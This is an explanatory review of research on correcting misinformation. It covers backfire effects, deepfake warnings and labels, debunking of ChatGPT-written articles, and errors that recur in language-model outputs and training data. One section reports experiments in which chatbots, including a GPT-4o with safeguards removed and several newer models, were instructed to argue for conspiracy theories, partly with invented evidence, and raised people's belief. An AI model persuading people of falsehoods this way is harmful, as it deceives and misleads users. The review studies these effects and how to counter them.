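If 100 people rate a myth twice, a week apart, without seeing a correction, 20 of them might give a higher rating the second time because they were unsure or not paying much attention. If another 100 people read a correction between the two ratings and 15 of them give a higher rating, a researcher with only this second group might report that the correction backfired for 15% of people. But ratings rose for even more people in the group that saw no correction, so the increases are not evidence that the correction backfired. Asking several questions about each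 belief also helps researchers avoid this mistake, because some of the random errors cancel out.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, included a group that received no correction. They also checked whether apparent backfire was more common for beliefs tied to people's worldview or for questions that people answered inconsistently. It was strongly linked to reliability, in that the less consistently people answered a question, the more often the correction seemed to backfire.

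In 2017, Pluviano and co-workers reported that a list of vaccine myths and facts had backfired. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a replication with better measurement, which asked several questions for each outcome before the correction, just after it and a week later. The replication also tested a list of only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have been especially likely to backfire. The backfire effect did not reappear.

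Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which could just as easily make corrections look more effective than they are. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* gives a reason to think this distortion is small: corrections have similar effects on direct questions about belief and on inference questions, whose purpose is harder to guess.

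### The revised advice and the remaining risks

Five of the 2012 review's eight closing recommendations mention a backfire effect. In the 2020 handbook, Lewandowsky and colleagues wrote that backfire effects occur only occasionally and that fear of them is no reason to leave misinformation uncorrected. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick went further that year, calling earlier advice to avoid repeating a myth at all "unwarranted" and citing the 2012 review as one source of that advice.

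They still had one reservation, which was about framing. An official who announces that there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming but still leave them thinking of climate policy as a tax. Ecker and co-workers' 2022 review of the field also gives a reason to sometimes leave an obscure falsehood uncorrected, since a correction can draw attention to the falsehood's source and adopt that source's framing of the issue. Both concerns apply even if the correction doesn't make anyone believe the falsehood.

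The best evidence that corrections can still backfire involves denials that people have reason to distrust. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, followed up a 2021 report by Autry and Duarte that denying something nobody had claimed could make people believe it. Two experiments with invented news stories found no such effect, even after a week. In a third, with 276 people, some denials came from sources with a vested interest, such as a city spokesperson who said that a budget deficit had nothing to do with the cost of a stadium.

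When participants answered in their own words, these suspicious denials made them more likely to blame the stadium or whatever else the source had denied. One wrote that since the city said it wasn't the arena, it probably was. On rating scales, the same denials had no detectable effect. The difference may come from the method. People almost never write down a cause they haven't heard of, so any mention of it raises the score. But the reaction is reasonable. An organisation that wants to deny a rumour about itself would do better to have someone independent present the evidence, and might stay silent if hardly anyone has heard the rumour.

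Some of the evidence against familiarity backfire is also weaker than it looks. Prike and colleagues list several studies of reminders among those that failed to find the effect. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, those studies could not have detected it, because they did not measure participants' belief in every item they had read. The experiments by Swire, Ecker and their colleagues do not have this flaw.

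Corrections may also do harm by making people too suspicious. *From emergence to amplification*, a recent review of health misinformation, cites research by Hoes and co-workers in which fact-checks and media literacy tips could make people doubt true information as well as false. A test that covers only the myth would not detect this, so anyone evaluating a correction should include true statements too.

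The most recent claim of a backfire effect comes from an experiment on persuasion. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts, 12 moved towards higher spending, which Wise and colleagues interpret as backfire. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and none of the chatbots was correcting a false belief.

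## Correcting falsehoods made with AI

Most of the experiments described so far used short written reports. Since 2022, Lewandowsky and Ecker have also helped to test corrections of chatbot-written articles and of deepfakes, which are videos made or altered with AI to show someone saying or doing something they didn't. As in the older experiments, warnings and corrections help but usually leave some of the falsehood's influence in place. Other researchers have had more success in correcting people after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory.

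### A fake video

The usual response to a deepfake is to label it as one. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested such labels in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

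The second experiment had all the groups needed to work out remaining influence. The baseline group watched a genuine recording in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Some of the people who watched the deepfake first read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others first read a specific warning that this video was one.

| What people watched | Mean guilt rating | Remaining influence |
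|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out (baseline) | −0.29 | 0% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 100% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 42% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 37% |

The last column applies the formula for remaining influence to Clark and Lewandowsky's means; they did not report these percentages themselves. For the specific warning, the calculation is (0.62 + 0.29) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29). The percentages are rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people. The first experiment had no unwarned group and the third had no baseline, so neither gives a comparable figure, but warned viewers relied on the deepfake in both. In the third experiment, the deepfake showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. After a specific warning, 56% of viewers still concluded from the deepfake that she had eaten meat, compared with 88% of unwarned viewers.

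Many viewers who accepted the warning still relied on the video, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the video's continued influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still cited it as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. The proportion was also about half in the other two experiments (21 of 47 and 15 of 30). In the baseline groups it was 10–12%.

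Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may have contributed to the result. Carter was a fictional character, and the deepfake was fake even within his story. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge, much as viewers of a crime film consider the murderer guilty even though the film is made up. Their written explanations gave no sign of this, but the experiments can't rule it out. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which he revealed in the last few seconds. If the warning made some people stop listening, this rule would have removed them and made the warning look less effective than it was.

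In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning works better when viewers also have reason to distrust the person in the video. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK, who read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen the driver and named a local politician. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely false.

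In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Spearing and colleagues expected listeners to trust the Indian accent less, as earlier research on accents suggested, but the Indian accent made the politician seem guiltier. They suspect that British listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered the guilt ratings, and so did the warning, but the warning lowered them less when she had been discredited. One likely reason is that a discredited witness had less influence to begin with, so there was less for the warning to remove. Discrediting her and giving the warning together removed only about half of the effect that the respected witness had without a warning.

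Discrediting the woman would be a bad idea outside the laboratory anyway, because the person shown in a deepfake is not its source and may be as much a victim as the person accused. Spearing and colleagues do not recommend the technique and suggest that future studies try discrediting the maker of the video.

They also suggest that so much influence survives a warning because ruling out the politician as the driver, without naming another, leaves a gap in the viewer's mental model. This is plausible but untested, because no version of the experiment named another driver. It also fits the Carter video less well, because once the confession turns out to be fake, there is no bribe left to explain, only why someone made the video. A fuller correction could say who made it and why, or how investigators found out it was fake. Spearing and colleagues propose testing both kinds of explanation.

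The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out that, under the EU's AI Act, those who deploy AI systems must tell people when they are exposed to a deepfake, or to AI-generated content on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. People can learn from such a label how the content was made, but not whether it is false.

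A label's wording can matter. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. All these effects are modest, and the experiments had no baseline for measuring how much the labeled posts still influenced belief.

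### A false article

For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to produce misleading articles supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either one of these articles or a harmless baseline text, then rated their agreement with statements such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society". The misleading articles swayed readers whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author, with no clear difference between the two.

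In the first experiment, one group read ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Another group read a passage before the article saying that AI-generated text can repeat human biases and contain falsehoods. The second experiment used a new article full of invented experts and statistics, along with a longer version of the advance passage. It also added a 77-word debunking after the article, which summarised the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading.

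| Response to the article | Approximate remaining influence |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer afterwards (experiment 1) | 90% |
| Attack on trust in AI beforehand (experiment 1) | 89% |
| Attack on trust in AI beforehand (experiment 2) | 70% |
| Debunking afterwards (experiment 2) | 57% |
| Attack beforehand and debunking afterwards (experiment 2) | 24% |

These percentages are estimates from the F statistics that Spearing and colleagues report for comparisons between groups. When groups are about the same size, as they were here, the square root of F is roughly proportional to the difference between their averages. For the debunking, F was 12.05 when comparing corrected readers with the baseline and 37.51 when comparing uncorrected readers with it. Dividing the first square root by the second gives 57%.

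Only the debunking and the combination reduced reliance on the article by a statistically significant amount. The best estimate is that about a quarter of the article's influence remained after the combination. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated this influence, because people who received it did not differ detectably from the baseline, but their statistical test gave only weak evidence of no difference.

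The advance attack lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but on its own it did not detectably reduce their reliance on the article. Readers who know that AI can invent evidence still can't tell which professor or statistic is invented. Judging such a campaign by whether people trust AI less would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it had protected them against this article. The attack seems to have become useful once the debunking told readers that this particular article was misleading.

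The debunking might also have done better if it had answered each of the article's seven misleading arguments.

### A chatbot that has argued for something false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In most versions, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

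The chatbot in the first experiment was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On average, it raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which was about as persuasive in both directions.

Everyone the chatbot had tried to mislead then received a two-part correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 in the first conversation. It fell to 10 after the second, in which the chatbot explained,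 among other things, that the trails are condensation from aircraft engines.

That case was extreme, but average belief moved in the same direction. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. With that starting level as the baseline, the formula for remaining influence gives a negative result.

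Comparing people's final belief with their starting belief may overstate how well the correction worked, however, because the correction both withdrew the chatbot's claims and gave people reasons to doubt the theory. People who heard only arguments against the theory ended up about 12 points below their starting belief, and those who were misled and then corrected still believed it more than this group did. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions, but some of the first chatbot's influence may have persisted.

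Even so, the results look much better than those for deepfakes, and the main reason is probably the correction itself. The deepfake warnings were a few sentences long, came before the video and gave no evidence about whether Carter took a bribe. The second chatbot answered the claims each person had just heard, and could offer another explanation for whatever had seemed suspicious. It could also draw on plenty of evidence about aircraft trails, whereas nobody can look up whether a fictional official took a bribe.

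The way belief was measured may also have made the correction look more effective. Costello and colleagues asked people directly how much they believed the theory, straight after telling them that an AI had probably misled them. Some people may have given the answer that seemed expected, and the correction's effect may have faded later. The participants also started out undecided, with ratings between 25 and 75, so the results may not apply to convinced believers. No experiment has yet given the same kind of correction to people misled by a video and people misled by a chatbot, so the medium could still account for part of the difference.

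Such corrections would be hard to reproduce in everyday life because the second chatbot had access to the first one's instructions and all of its responses. A journalist or health official doesn't know what a chatbot has told someone in private, and can only correct the claims that seem most common.

Some misleading conversations also contain few false claims. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, the chatbot still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. It could do this by stressing facts that looked suspicious and leaving out their context. Marking individual claims as false would achieve little here, so the correction has to supply the missing context and address the conclusion.

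It is better if the chatbot never makes the misleading case. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. In the fourth experiment, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

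Chatbots that correct people may not teach them to spot falsehoods on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Accuracy rose by 21% on average when a chatbot discussed the items with them. But they did 15.3% worse at judging new items alone in the fourth week than at the start. Each unaided test had only four new items per person, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

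### What warnings cost true material

A warning can also make people doubt something real. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky put the same warnings before a genuine recording of Carter's confession. The mean guilt rating was 2.18 without a warning, 1.49 after the generic warning and 1.29 after the specific one, which was false in this case. Measured against the baseline of −0.29, the generic warning removed about 28% of the genuine video's effect, compared with 58% of the deepfake's. That difference could easily be chance, and the generic warning did not make viewers of either video more likely to call it a deepfake. It seems to have made them more cautious about what they saw in general, rather than better at telling the two apart.

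Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes. This conflicts with the 2020 handbook, which supports general warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky's advice makes sense where most videos are real, because a general warning then mostly affects genuine ones. They also urge people to be certain that a video is fake before labelling it. A wrong label discredits true evidence and helps politicians dismiss embarrassing recordings as deepfakes, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". In the third experiment, a false label on the genuine video had a smaller effect, lowering the rating from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could have been due to chance.

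Labels on text carry a similar risk. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which an "AI-generated" label made both true and false news headlines seem less accurate, because people assumed AI had made up the whole story. There is also evidence of the opposite problem, that people who see labels on some items take unlabelled ones to be accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about the video also made people trust the accompanying voiceover less. That is weaker evidence of harm, since it is reasonable to be wary of commentary attached to a fake.

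### Errors that return through language models

Corrections now reach language models as well as human readers. Language models write articles from material they find online, and other models may later use those articles as sources. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this cycle with four models and 12 factual topics. In each round, the models wrote short articles from a set of sources, most of which gave a false version of a fact and a few the correct one. In one condition, the next round's sources included the models' previous articles. In the other, outside material replaced them.

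By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles were fed back to the models, and in 85 of 96 when they were not. But fewer articles endorsed the claim with feedback (14) than without it (22). The models tended to report it as something others were saying, which kept all the details available for the next writer. The differences were seven or eight articles and varied between topics and models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

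Liu then removed the false details from some of the earlier articles to see whether this would stop the error from spreading. It made almost no difference on the 12 main topics. For example, after an edit removed the false claim that a NASA briefing took place in Houston, a model still wrote that most posts placed it there, because other sources still contained the claim. Correcting one's own article may therefore do little while copies of the error remain elsewhere. However, the sources in these simulations only contradicted one another, and none was an official correction.

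Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined whether errors the EU has corrected in its laws remain in a public dataset of EU law used to train language models. The EU publishes correction notices, but the original text stays available. Of the 2,082 passages Gracia could check, 1,989 (95.5%) still contained the error. For instance, the French text of one directive still required employers to keep records for at least one year, when the corrected period is two.

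Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about such passages without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% matched the uncorrected version, close to what guessing would produce. Gracia could not show that the errors came from the datasets, and an AI model did most of the checking and scoring.

Given both versions side by side, the models picked the corrected one only 53% of the time. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the results also suggest that anyone publishing a correction could take the simple precaution of dating it, calling it a correction and linking it to the original. Gracia did not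 test whether such labels would work as well in training data as in a prompt.
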